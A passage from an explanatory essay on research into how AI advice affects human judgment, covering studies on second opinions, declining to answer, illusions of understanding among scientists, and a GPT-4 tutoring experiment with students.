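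In *Does More Advice Help?*, people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice. Letting people request the second opinion instead sometimes avoided this second effect. People can also decline to answer when they don't know, which is often the best choice if a mistake would have serious consequences. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to decline, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

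Vaccaro and colleagues instead favour deciding in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI will each do. This removes the need to judge every answer separately. Only three of their experiments tried it, and the small average gain could have been due to chance.

### Whether AI makes researchers overestimate what they understand

All these measures concern whether someone gets the right answer. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that scientists can get right answers from AI and still be worse off, because they may think they understand more than they do.

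Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that people depend on knowledge held by others and easily mistake it for their own. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. An AI tool that predicts a result accurately could give a scientist the same false sense of understanding the result. Messeri and Crockett also describe two related illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools, and they may believe the tools are neutral when they reflect the data and people behind them. If a whole field uses the same few tools, fewer people will be able to notice what the field is missing.

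Experiments support the psychology behind the first step. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly. It is much less certain that AI has this effect on researchers. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had a chatbot, but people can be confident in an answer without feeling that they understand it.

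Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without it, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam they took without help, though they didn't think they had learned less. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely prevented the harm. This is good evidence that students can misjudge what they have learned from AI, but a student doing exercises is in a different position from a scientist who already knows the field.

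The AI-written expositions of the Riemann proof would allow a more direct test. One group of mathematicians could read an exposition while another worked through the same argument with a colleague who knows it. Both groups would rate their understanding, then predict what happens to the proof when the experimenter changes one of its assumptions. If Messeri and Crockett are right, the first group would overestimate its understanding more than the second group would.
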